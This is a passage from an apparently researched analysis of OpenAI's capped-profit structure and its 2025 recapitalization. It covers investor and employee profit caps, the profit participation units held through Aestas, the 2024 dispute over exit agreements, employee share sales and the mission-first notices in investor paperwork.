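Investors in the two most recent rounds could reportedly demand back as much as $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI missed its deadlines for restructuring. It is less certain that they had explicitly demanded an end to the caps. *Not for Private Gain* referred to credible reports that they had. The Information described the commitment to Thrive Capital and SoftBank, two of the largest new backers, as a promise that OpenAI would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and replace profit-sharing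 units with stock. Ordinary stock has no cap, so keeping this promise would in practice remove the caps.

### The May 2025 announcement

OpenAI announced on May 5, 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. This reversed a December 2024 plan under which a new corporation would have run the business and the nonprofit would have become a shareholder with its own charitable projects. OpenAI still planned to end the caps. Altman told employees in a letter that everyone would have stock in "a normal capital structure".

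He said the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as though there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many great AGI companies. He did not explain why, but the reason is presumably the size of the profits. If only one company had AGI, it might earn almost without limit, so somebody had to decide in advance who would get the profits above the caps. If many companies have AGI, competition should limit each one's earnings, and profits may never exceed the caps.

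This is a decent argument that the residual had become less valuable, but it doesn't explain well why investors wanted the caps gone. If OpenAI was unlikely to earn enough to reach the caps, removing them would have been worth very little. The caps may have been a nuisance even when they did not bind, because a fund has to value its holdings and a capped claim on future profits is hard to value. Another reason is that the later investors had bought at high valuations. With a low multiple, they could have reached their cap if OpenAI was very successful, even without a monopoly on AGI.

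Altman had also given a different reason for the caps. In a June 2021 interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, which *Not for Private Gain* quotes, he said OpenAI had been "very nervous" about an incentive for unlimited profit. With such powerful systems, he said, "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely". He was concerned about how a company behaves while it is building AGI, regardless of who receives the money afterwards. Competition does not weaken that concern, because rivals, if anything, increase the pressure to maximize profit.

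Investors seemed content. SoftBank's finance chief told analysts that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's point of view, and one investor told The Information that it was the "best outcome given the parameters that exist right now". The Information also noted that without caps OpenAI could again consider selling shares to the public.

### The October 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI completed the exchange on October 28, 2025. OpenAI Nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone with a stake now owns the same kind of stock, which rises and falls in proportion to the company's value. The holdings at closing were:

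- OpenAI Foundation: 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant
- Microsoft: roughly 27%
- Current and former employees and other investors: 47%

These figures imply a total value of $500 billion. They do not show how OpenAI converted each type of capped interest into stock, such as how much a first-round investor with a 100x cap received compared with a later investor with a single-digit cap.

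The Foundation's 26% and its warrant replaced the nonprofit's two earlier interests, the capped stake it had received in 2019 and the residual. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price. The Foundation receives shares under this one only if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares it receives. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that OpenAI did not publish the number of shares involved.

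The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously after consulting independent financial advisers. OpenAI had also spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced conditions on safety and the nonprofit's control. None of the conditions that Transformer described put a new limit on investors' returns.

### Was the nonprofit paid enough?

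Critics objected that the nonprofit had sold its most valuable asset for too little. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that swapping the residual for 26% meant "voluntarily surrendering tens or hundreds of billions of dollars" to which humanity was already entitled. It cited Brockman's statement that "all but a fraction" of the money would go back to the world. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quoted the group's objection in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. According to Transformer, he had also argued that a fair-market exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

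OpenAI replied that the 26% stake and the warrant together positioned the Foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". It had also told California's attorney general that stock would give the nonprofit money to use sooner. That is a real advantage, because the residual would have paid nothing until OpenAI had paid every investor and employee in full, perhaps decades later. With stock, the Foundation could immediately announce a $25 billion programme for health research and protection against AI's risks.

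In 2019, though, OpenAI expected the nonprofit's residual to be far larger than everyone else's returns. Being the largest single beneficiary is much less than that, and at closing the Foundation was not even the largest shareholder.

Which arrangement pays the nonprofit more depends on how much OpenAI eventually distributes and on the total of the old caps. The caps reported in 2023 totaled $242 billion. If they had all compounded at 20% a year for ten years, with nothing paid in the meantime, they would have reached about $1.5 trillion. The comparison below leaves out the nonprofit's old capped stake, its warrant and any dilution of its 26% stake from new shares.

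| Total profit paid out | Residual, with caps of $242 billion | Residual, with caps of $1.5 trillion | 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $58 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $758 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the old terms once payouts pass about $327 billion with the lower caps, or about $2 trillion with the higher ones. So the Midas Project was right that the nonprofit gave up an enormous sum in the outcomes OpenAI was founded to prepare for. But "already entitled" is too strong, because the entitlement depended on profits that OpenAI had not made and might never make.

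The $500 billion valuation allows a rough check on Mowshowitz's figure. If it was a fair estimate of what all of OpenAI's future payouts were worth in 2025, and investors could never receive more than $242 billion of them, then at least $258 billion, or 52%, belonged to the nonprofit. For a 26% stake to have been fair without the warrant, the capped claims would have had to be worth $370 billion. They may well have been, since the $242 billion leaves out employees, the first round, everyone who invested after January 2023, and any annual increase in the caps.

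The one outside offer to compare is Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit in February 2025, which OpenAI's lawyers dismissed as a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. By October, the Foundation's stock was worth more than that, and the Foundation had kept the control of the company that Musk was trying to buy. But OpenAI's value was rising quickly, so the bid is a weak guide to the October price.

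Knowing the total of the caps in force on the day of the exchange would settle much of this. *Not for Private Gain* had urged the two attorneys general to ask for OpenAI's internal analyses of the expected value of the profits above the caps, and what the nonprofit would receive for giving them up. OpenAI's public account of the recapitalization covers only what the nonprofit received, and omits the size of the warrant.

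## What did employees hold, and on what conditions?

OpenAI paid its employees partly in profit participation units (PPUs). A PPU was a contractual right to a small percentage of OpenAI's future profits, up to a cap. It was not stock, because neither OpenAI LP nor the limited liability companies that followed it had ordinary stock to issue.

Start-ups often pay lower salaries than large technology companies and make up the difference with stock or options, which can become very valuable if the company succeeds. OpenAI had been losing people over pay, and in March 2019 it said the partnership would let it attract employees with "startup-like equity". OpenAI's profit participation units (PPUs) resemble three common forms of equity pay.

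| | What the holder gets | What the holder pays | When it produces money | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock option | The right to buy shares at a price fixed on the day of the grant | That price | When the holder buys shares and sells them for more | Only after buying the shares |
| Restricted stock unit (RSU) | A share, once the holder has met the conditions | Nothing | When the holder sells the share or the company pays a dividend | Only after receiving the share |
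| Profits interest | Part of a partnership's profits, often above a threshold set at the grant | Nothing | When the partnership distributes profits or someone buys the interest | Depends on the contract |
| PPU | A percentage of OpenAI's profits, up to a cap | Nothing | When OpenAI distributes profits or someone buys the unit | None over who runs OpenAI |

PPUs most closely match profits interests. Suppose a company worth $10 million grants an employee a 1% profits interest with a $10 million threshold. If the owners later sell the company for $15 million, she gets 1% of the $5 million above the threshold, or $50,000. If they sell for $10 million or less, she gets nothing. In *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, a column for the business site Sherwood News, Raines called PPUs "functionally similar" to these interests.

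OpenAI has not disclosed whether PPUs had a threshold, but the way they were valued suggests that they did. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), former employees had to send the US tax authority a document with every grant, stating that the grant's fair market value was $0. Meanwhile, OpenAI was telling recruits that the units were valuable, based on the latest price investors had paid for them. Both valuations could be right if there was a threshold, because a new unit would have paid nothing had OpenAI closed the next day, but an investor might still have paid for the chance of later profits.

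Raines also warned that PPUs have "zero intrinsic value" if the company never makes a profit, whereas ordinary shares can still be valuable. He gave the example of Uber, which went public before it had ever made a profit. This slightly overstates the contrast, because people who bought Uber's shares were also hoping for profits, and OpenAI's unit holders had a claim on whatever their holding company distributed if it closed. The practical difference was that OpenAI employees needed the company's permission to sell, while Uber employees could eventually sell to anyone.

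### When did employees start to receive PPUs?

It is unclear when OpenAI adopted the name "PPU". The 2019 announcement does not use it, and the 2023 contract for employees' interests refers only to "Units". The Information's report on a sale that spring called the interests "employee profit units". By the second half of 2024, "PPU" was the usual term, at least on Levels.fyi, a pay-comparison site that Raines quotes.

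The first grants may have had a different legal form from later holdings. The purple box at the head of the 2019 paperwork referred to employees, like investors, as limited partners in OpenAI LP, but by April 2023 they held their interests through a separate company, Aestas, LLC. At least one harsh condition, a rule allowing OpenAI to cancel departing employees' units, seems to have carried over. In a message leaked to the news site Vox and quoted by Hasnain on a blog, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the rule had existed since 2019.

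### The cap on an employee's return

OpenAI gave no figure for employees when it announced the caps in 2019. The investors' formula, 100 times the money invested, can't be applied directly to employees, because they invested none. Greg Brockman, an extreme example, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth close to $30 billion and that he had never put money into the company, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. That is about six times the most Khosla Ventures could have received under its original cap.

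OpenAI therefore needed some other starting point, such as the units' value on the day it granted them. Suppose an engineer joins when OpenAI is worth $20 billion and receives units worth $400,000, which entitle her to 0.002% of all payouts. Her cap is ten times that starting value, a multiple chosen only for this example. She earns the units over four years on the schedule in the 2023 contract.

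| Time since grant | Units earned | Value at grant | Most they can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 12 months | 25% | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 30 months | 62.5% | $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| 48 months | 100% | $400,000 | $4 million |

If she stays for four years and OpenAI eventually pays out $50 billion, she gets $1 million. She reaches her $4 million cap once total payouts reach $200 billion, and OpenAI Nonprofit receives her share of anything beyond that.

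The employee could also sell her units. If OpenAI's value rose to $100 billion and her percentage stayed the same, they might fetch $2 million. A buyer who took over her $4 million cap could at most double his money. At a valuation of $180 billion, he would pay $3.6 million for a claim that could never return more than $4 million, which is a poor bet. If the cap passed to the buyer, the price of a unit should have levelled off well before reaching the cap.

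### The Aestas agreement

The best public evidence of employees' terms is the part of OpenAI's April 10, 2023 agreement for Aestas that Vox published in May 2024. The agreement replaced an earlier version and came four years after OpenAI announced the partnership, so it is good evidence of the terms in 2023 but not of what the first employees signed. The published part also lacks the provisions on dividing and distributing profits, where an employee's cap would most likely appear.

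OpenAI GP, the company through which OpenAI Nonprofit controlled the business, managed Aestas. Altman signed the agreement as OpenAI GP's chief executive. OpenAI GP also signed for the members as their attorney-in-fact (someone with authority to sign for another person), so Altman's signature appears for both sides. Such powers of attorney are common in investment partnerships, but this arrangement means employees did not negotiate this version line by line.

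Employees earned their units gradually, a process called vesting. The first 25% vested one year after the grant, and the rest vested in equal monthly portions over the next three years. OpenAI could agree on a different schedule with any individual.

No member could transfer units, even indirectly, without the company's consent, partly for legal reasons. For example, the agreement prohibited transfers that would give Aestas more than 2,000 holders of record or make it a publicly traded partnership. The company could also refuse consent for its own reasons.

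The investors' terms did not settle whether a buyer took over the seller's cap, but the transfer rules suggest an answer for employees' units. Under section 7.2(e), the "economic attributes" of an interest passed to the buyer in proportion to the amount sold, unless the company agreed otherwise. The section does not mention caps, but a cap is an economic attribute in any ordinary sense, so the cap probably stayed with the unit by default.

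In practice, employees could sell units only through tender offers that the manager organized or approved. The manager decided when to hold a tender offer, who could take part, how many units they could sell, and at what price. The agreement did not require the manager to hold any.

### What happened when someone left

The company could force a member to withdraw as soon as she stopped working for OpenAI. She lost her unvested units, which is normal at start-ups. She kept her vested units but became an "assignee", with a right to payments and almost no other rights. An assignee could not vote on the company's affairs or see its books. If she suspected that Aestas had underpaid her, she could hire an accounting firm to check, at her own expense and at most once a year. The firm could tell her only whether she had received everything she was owed.

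The company could also buy out an assignee at any time, at "Fair Market Value" in cash. Documents valued each new grant at $0, and former employees asked OpenAI whether the clause meant they could lose their units for nothing, according to CNBC. OpenAI answered that it had never required a repurchase at $0. The fear was probably exaggerated, since a unit's value when granted is a poor guide to its value years later, when investors are paying millions for such units. But the public part of the agreement omits the definition of fair market value, and a holder could not stop a buyout.

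Section 7.5(c) was harsher. It gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a general release, a promise not to sue over anything that had already happened. If she did not sign, the company cancelled all her units as of the day she left, and she had to return any payments she had received on them since. She had already lost her unvested units, so this penalty could affect only her vested ones. The same rule applied if an employee died, but her estate had to sign.

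OpenAI could not use the release to take away a departing employee's right to indemnification, or her right to sue over things that happened after she left. Otherwise, the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which left OpenAI to write it.

A member who signed could still lose her units. Under section 7.3(b)(2), the company could remove her if it decided in good faith that her continued full membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, or if there was "Cause", which in employment contracts usually means serious misconduct. Under section 7.5(d), it could then cancel all of her units at its sole discretion. The good-faith test offered some protection, because the company needed an honest reason to remove her, but a company could honestly believe that a prominent critic was bad for its interests.

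### The dispute of May 2024

On May 17, 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an exit agreement that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the restriction existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage that Willison, a software developer, quoted on his blog.

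The demand for lifelong silence went well beyond the release in section 7.5(c), which covers legal claims and does not mention criticism. A departing employee who offered to sign a release of legal claims alone, but refused to promise silence, could have argued that she had met the condition and should keep her units. OpenAI could have replied that it could decide the form of the release. No court is known to have ruled on the point. With millions of dollars at stake and OpenAI in control of future sales, few people would have wanted to test the question in court.

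Altman said the next day that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that he had not known about the threats. The following Wednesday, Vox published the Aestas agreement with his signature on it, Business Insider reported. The signature does not prove that he had read section 7.5(c), since chief executives sign many long contracts. The evidence about Kwon is more direct. He told staff that his team had noticed the problem only about a month earlier, but he had signed a separation letter, quoted by Hasnain, that stated in plain language that the recipient had to sign a release within 60 days to keep her vested units.

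Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Restrictions on selling private stock, by contrast, are common. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be playing hardball with its restrictions but was far from the only company to do so.

OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones, unless the obligation was mutual. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson told CNBC.

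The memo removed the threat of cancellation but left OpenAI in control of tender offers. The exit paperwork had also stated that employees who left without signing a release could not take part in future sales. For someone whose units might not pay a profit for decades, exclusion from every sale was nearly as bad as cancellation. In late May, one former employee wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell. He had not received an answer when CNBC published its story on June 11. OpenAI told CNBC that all eligible holders had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed on leaving.

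Former employees had less opportunity to sell than current staff, even at the same price. In at least two tender offers, they could sell no more than $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current staff, and they usually had to wait months longer. Those who had joined competitors could sell only through separate private deals. OpenAI said this was because the law required it to give all participants in a tender offer the same information, which in the past had included unannounced deals with Microsoft. That is a fair reason not to send the documents to a rival's employees, but it doesn't explain the lower limit for former employees who hadn't joined a competitor.

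OpenAI changed its policy in June 2024 to let current and former employees take part in annual tender offers on equal terms, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Real Estate Rhythms' summary of that story, also titled *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*, adds that OpenAI dropped its right to force a repurchase, but a brief summary is weak evidence for an important change to a contract.

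In the next sale, SoftBank offered in December 2024 to buy up to $1.6 billion of employees' holdings. Current and former employees could each apply to sell up to $10 million. But if they offered more than SoftBank wanted to buy, current employees came first and former employees could count on only $2 million each, according to Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*. This was a real possibility, since eligible holdings came to $2 billion. OpenAI seemed to relax its treatment of competitors. Goldman noted that even Dario Amodei and other founders of the rival laboratory Anthropic appeared to qualify.

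### How employees made money before OpenAI did

These sales made employees rich while OpenAI was losing money. In 2024 it was on course to lose as much as $5 billion, according to a report that Raines cites. The employees' cash came from investors who expected OpenAI's profits, or at least its valuation, to grow.

CNBC obtained OpenAI's own account of the first three tender offers, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) gives the price of the third. Details of later sales come from Goldman, Fortune (2025) and The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*.

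| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Amount | Limit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Not reported | Not reported | See below |
| April–June 2023 | About $27 billion | Not reported | See below |
| November 2023–March 2024 | $86 billion | Not reported | See below |
| December 2024 | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | $10 million |
| By August 2025 | $300 billion | $1 billion | Not reported |
| October 2025 | $500 billion, as planned in August | $6.6 billion | $30 million |

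The limits of $2 million and $10 million applied in at least two of the first three offers, but CNBC did not identify which. OpenAI was preparing the third offer when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, so staff stood to gain or lose a good deal of money depending on how that crisis ended.

The table is incomplete. According to figures from The Information cited in *AI liquidity* (Wilson 2026), OpenAI had completed at least eight sales by June 2026, worth more than $9 billion to its employees. The three sales of known size could account for that whole amount, which suggests the others were fairly small.

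In the December 2024 sale, sellers could offer only units that OpenAI had granted more than two years earlier, and a two-year rule applied again in 2025. Many staff who joined after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 therefore had their first chance to sell in October 2025. More than 600 people sold that month. About 75 of them sold the full $30 million each, for a combined $2.25 billion or so, a third of the total.

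### Did the cap matter to employees?

The limits on each sale, which press reports sometimes also call caps, clearly mattered to the people who reached them. There is much less evidence that the cap on lifetime returns mattered.

The best evidence is how buyers priced the units. According to the Levels.fyi account that Raines quotes, all PPUs had the same value, and investors bought them directly from employees at one price. If each unit had a cap based on its value at grant, and that cap still applied after a sale, a 2019 unit would have been much closer to its cap than a 2022 unit and should have been worth less. In the example above, the engineer's units could pay no more than ten times their value at grant, yet The Decoder reported that holdings from seven years earlier had risen more than a hundredfold.

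Employees' caps may have been far higher than ten times the value at grant, or OpenAI may have used its power to give buyers new caps. Buyers may also have expected the caps to be removed. That is a good explanation for the October 2025 purchases, since OpenAI had announced in May that it would remove them, and a reasonable one for those in December 2024, when recent investors were already pressing for ordinary stock. It is a weaker explanation for spring 2023, when investors who bought at a $27 billion valuation had no public reason to think the caps would end, though the annual increase reported that year would have made them less restrictive.

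The chance to sell early also undermined the purpose of the cap. Altman had said that OpenAI did not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely. But an employee who could sell some units every year or so gained from a higher valuation at the next sale, whether or not any profit followed. A cap on eventual payouts limits that gain only if buyers take it into account, and the prices they paid suggest that they mostly didn't.

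The cap might have mattered more to an employee who planned to keep her units until OpenAI distributed profits. She would have given up any profits above the cap and could not have diversified in the meantime. Few employees seem to have been willing to wait that long. According to Wilson, Javier Avalos, who runs the private-markets data firm Caplight, described growing pressure from fully vested staff to let them sell.

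### What the units became

The October 2025 recapitalization converted employees' units into the same uncapped stock that everyone else received. The chair of OpenAI's board announced it in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). OpenAI counts employees' holdings together with those of other investors, so the employees' own share is not public. It is also not known whether the number of shares an employee got for each unit depended on the grant date.

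The newest employees receive RSUs, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide from the wealth-management firm Aspiriant. The guide still lists PPUs as a feature of OpenAI's pay, months after the exchange, but this is probably the old name for the stock that replaced the units.

Vesting has also become easier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut the wait before a new employee's first equity vests from twelve months to six in April 2025, and abolished it that December. Selling still depended on the company. OpenAI (2025) had warned in July 2025 that any transfer of its equity without written consent was void, including sales through investment vehicles or digital tokens. Organized sales have continued since the exchange. *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*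 (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of stock from its staff at a valuation of $852 billion.

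## What did the investors' documents say about mission, profit and donations?

OpenAI told investors and employees, in a large purple box at the top of the paperwork they signed, that its mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit. In some versions, it also advised investors to think of their investment as something like a donation.

Four versions of this notice are public. The oldest is in the term sheet that Sam Altman emailed to Elon Musk in August 2018, which Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* quotes at length. OpenAI displayed the second in its March 2019 announcement. The third opens the April 2023 agreement for Aestas, the company through which employees held their units. The fourth, which OpenAI posted on its website, comes from the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the company that received Microsoft's $10 billion commitment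 in 2023.

| | Term sheet, August 2018 | Purple box, March 2019 | Aestas notice, April 2023 | OpenAI Global notice, on the website in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who owes the duty to the mission | "We" | The general partner | The company (Aestas) | The company (OpenAI Global) |
| There may never be a profit, and no one has to make one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
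| OpenAI may reinvest its cash without owing investors anything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The directors' duties run only to the nonprofit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Investors could lose everything | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Investors should think of a donation, since money may not matter after AGI | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The last three columns cover only the opening notice of each document. All three notices refer to a section 6.4 for details. OpenAI has not published that section, so a "no" means only that the clause is missing from the notice.

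The party that owed the duty changed with OpenAI's legal form. In 2019 the general partner, which made the partnership's decisions, owed it. By 2023 the businesses were limited liability companies, which have no general partner, so OpenAI assigned the duty to the company itself. The change probably made little practical difference, because OpenAI Nonprofit controlled the decisions either way. Even in 2019, OpenAI was loose about who owed the duty. The text of its announcement called the Charter the "primary fiduciary obligation" of OpenAI LP, but the box in the same post placed the duty on the general partner.

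### Did the signed 2019 agreement include the donation warning?

The donation warning appears in the first and last of the four texts, but not in the middle two. Aprill and colleagues quote the 2019 box as one unbroken passage and discuss the donation warning only in connection with OpenAI Global. OpenAI may have dropped the warning in 2019 and brought it back later, but the wording of the box suggests another explanation.

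In the 2019 box, OpenAI reserved the right to reinvest the cash flow of "the Operating Entity" or "the Partnership", which seem to be two different bodies. The Operating Entity was presumably OpenAI LP, which ran the laboratory. The Partnership would then be a second partnership, through which some investors or employees held their interests in OpenAI LP. The Aestas notice has the same structure, with OpenAI Global as the operating business and Aestas as the company that held employees' interests in it.

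If so, the donation warning appears in the two notices from documents about the operating business but not in the two from holding vehicles. OpenAI LP's own agreement could therefore have contained the warning in 2019, even though the box in the announcement did not.

OpenAI might have used different wording for Aestas because it was for employees, who had not invested any money. It would have made little sense to warn them about losing their capital or suggest that they view it as a gift. OpenAI also wrote in 2019 that its paperwork started with boxes "like this", so the wording could have varied between documents.

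This is still a guess, because it is not known who held interests through the second partnership. If outside investors did, the practical reason no longer applies. The announcement doesn't mention donations either, although OpenAI was otherwise frank there about the investors' prospects. The first investors probably saw the warning at some stage, because it was in OpenAI's official term sheet about six months earlier. It is uncertain whether the contract they signed included it.

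### The mission comes before profit

The mission-first clause is nearly identical in all four texts. It gives the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

Suppose OpenAI LP has a model that it could sell for $1 billion a year, but its safety researchers want another year of testing. The directors of an ordinary company could wait only if they believed that waiting would eventually benefit the stockholders, perhaps because an accident could ruin the business. OpenAI's general partner could wait because the mission required it, even if the investors were sure to lose money.

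OpenAI described the clause more strongly in the announcement than in the box, writing that investors and employees had agreed to put the Charter first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The box contains nothing that explicit about losing a stake. It refers to the general partner's duty to the mission as already existing, so the duty was presumably in section 6.4 or elsewhere in the agreement. OpenAI later treated the duty as binding, reporting in its tax return for 2023 that each of the charity's related organizations was "legally bound" to pursue the charity's mission.

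The clause gave OpenAI a lot of freedom to give up profit but did much less to stop it from pursuing profit. According to the Charter, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, and staying there costs billions of dollars. A general partner who wanted to sell the model without further testing could therefore argue that the mission needed the revenue. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the general partner was pursuing profit for the mission or as an end in itself.

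In the box, the mission was to ensure that safe AGI "is developed and benefits all of humanity". The charity's amended articles of incorporation, filed in April 2020 and quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, omit "is developed". Those words make it harder to argue that the mission could ever require everyone to stop building AGI. But neither version requires OpenAI to be the builder. Greg Brockman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in April 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI".

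The notice no longer appears on the page where OpenAI describes its structure. Since the 2025 recapitalization, investors have held ordinary stock in a public benefit corporation, whose directors normally have to balance its public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. A narrower mission-first rule survives. Not For Private Gain (2026), the group behind the open letter, wrote in September 2026 that the directors still cannot consider stockholders' financial interests in certain decisions.

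### No duty to make a profit or to pay it out

OpenAI told investors that it might never make a profit and that it was "under no obligation to do so". The second statement goes beyond the warning that any young company might give.

This makes the mission-first clause look redundant, since there is no need to rank the mission above an obligation that doesn't exist. OpenAI probably wanted both clauses so that the mission would still come first if a court found that the company owed its investors some effort to make money.

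Even if OpenAI made money, the reinvestment clause allowed it to spend "any or all" of its cash flow on research and development or related expenses, "without any obligation to the Limited Partners". If OpenAI LP had $1 billion left over at the end of a year, it could spend it all on computers, and the investors would have no claim for the payment they missed.

Ordinary companies also keep profits to invest in growth. Amazon, for example, has never paid a regular dividend. But OpenAI's investors, unlike Amazon's stockholders, could gain from that growth only up to a cap. Because the 100x cap did not rise over time, investors who took longer to reach it would also earn a lower annual return.

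Reinvestment could still help an investor far below her cap, because successful research would increase later profits. The conflict was worst near the cap. Suppose an investor has received $900 million of a possible $1 billion, and OpenAI has enough cash to pay her the rest. If it spends the cash on research that doubles its future profits, she still gets only $100 million, and later. Once the other partners have also reached their caps, the extra profits go to OpenAI Nonprofit, which also decides how to spend the cash.

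The clause covered research, development and related expenses, which probably include salaries and computing, but it didn't obviously let OpenAI LP give its cash to the nonprofit for an unrelated charitable programme. A payment like that would look more like a distribution of profit, and the nonprofit was due what remained after the capped claims.

### The directors' duties

In the term sheet, OpenAI also told investors that the fiduciary duties of the nonprofit's directors "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners". The directors already owed those duties to the nonprofit before it had any investors. The warning mattered because the same directors controlled the general partner.

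Altman gave a similar account in his May 2023 Senate testimony, which *Not for Private Gain* quotes. He said that each director had to act to further the nonprofit's mission, and that its principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". The second letter from the same group, in *Not for Private Gain*, adds that the operating company had changed its own duties by contract to match the nonprofit's. Without that change, the people running the company might have owed loyalty to both the charity and the investors.

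For example, Reid Hoffman was on the nonprofit's board in 2019 while his charitable foundation was an investor. Under the term sheet, he had to vote in the interests of OpenAI Nonprofit, even if his foundation lost money as a result.

### Standard warnings and unusual ones

Much of this paperwork was routine. Start-ups regularly warn investors that they could lose everything. The Aestas agreement has the usual securities warnings below its purple notice, stating that no regulator has approved the interests, that OpenAI has not registered them for public sale, and that holders face restrictions on selling them.

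Aprill and colleagues make roughly the same distinction. Discussing the OpenAI Global agreement, they call the high-risk warning conventional but the lack of any obligation to make a profit unusual. They describe the donation warning as "less common" and more dramatic.

Unusually for a risk warning, part of that warning was about what could happen if the company succeeded. OpenAI told investors that nobody could be sure "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", so an investor could receive her full return and find that it was not worth much.

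OpenAI did not explain in the notice how that could happen. AGI might make most things so cheap that $1 billion would buy little that other people could not also have, or governments might distribute goods without regard to who has money. Either would affect the owners of every other company too, so this part of the warning was a prediction about the world rather than a term of the investment.

Press accounts sometimes confused these points. *Investments are donations*, a 2024 article from the German technology news site heise online, gives uncertainty about money after AGI as the reason investors might not get their money back, and rules out the possibility of OpenAI failing or making no profit. But OpenAI had warned about both risks in separate sentences of the same notice. The article's title is also wrong, because investors had not donated anything.

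### What the donation sentence did

OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". This advice did not change anyone's rights, including investors' capped claim on profits.

Unlike the investors, Musk donated about $38 million to OpenAI Nonprofit and received no claim on its future profits. If he had invested the same amount in the first round, where returns were capped at 100 times the investment, he could have received up to $3.8 billion. OpenAI offered him a stake in the partnership, but he declined it.

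The sentence did not create a tax deduction either. A donor to a charity like OpenAI Nonprofit can usually deduct the gift from taxable income. Someone who buys an interest in a partnership gets something of value in return, so she has made no gift to deduct. If the investment fails, she may be able to claim a loss under a different tax rule.

The description may have been more accurate for Hoffman's foundation. American tax law treats a private foundation's investment much like a grant if its main purpose is charitable and making money is not a significant purpose. These are called "program-related investments". It is not known whether the foundation classified its stake in OpenAI LP as one.

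### Why OpenAI included it

The simplest explanation for the warning about the role of money is that Altman and his colleagues meant it. In the email that accompanied the term sheet, Altman told Musk that he did not plan to take any equity and liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted". He also took seriously the idea that AGI could transform the world. In an interview quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, he said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". The light cone is everything that a signal from Earth could ever reach. He added that it would not be okay for one group of investors to have all of that. Someone with these beliefs would have good reason to warn people who were about to invest.

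But a 100x return is a strange thing to offer a donor. Jared Birchall, Musk's money manager, saw the same term sheet, with its purple box, and thought the structure was ordinary. He wrote to Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that he was "a super fan of capitalism" but wasn't sure the terms fitted the story of a "noble cause for humanity". Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, quotes the message. Birchall worked for Musk, but he wrote this privately, years before the lawsuit, so he probably meant it.

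OpenAI may also have wanted legal protection. It put the warning at the top of the term sheet, in colour and between asterisks, so an investor would have found it hard to claim later that OpenAI had hidden the risk. It kept the sentence in the OpenAI Global agreement, although Microsoft was investing billions and was clearly not a donor. By then, OpenAI's lawyers may have been copying the sentence from one agreement to the next.

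Legal caution explains the boxed warning better than it explains the sentence about money after AGI. The clauses on profit and reinvestment already gave OpenAI most of the protection it needed, and a lawyer worried about lawsuits would have had little reason to speculate on that subject. Even a prominent warning may not be read carefully. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk at trial about the term sheet, which was apparently four pages long, he answered, "I didn't read the whole document," according to The Verge's *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?*.

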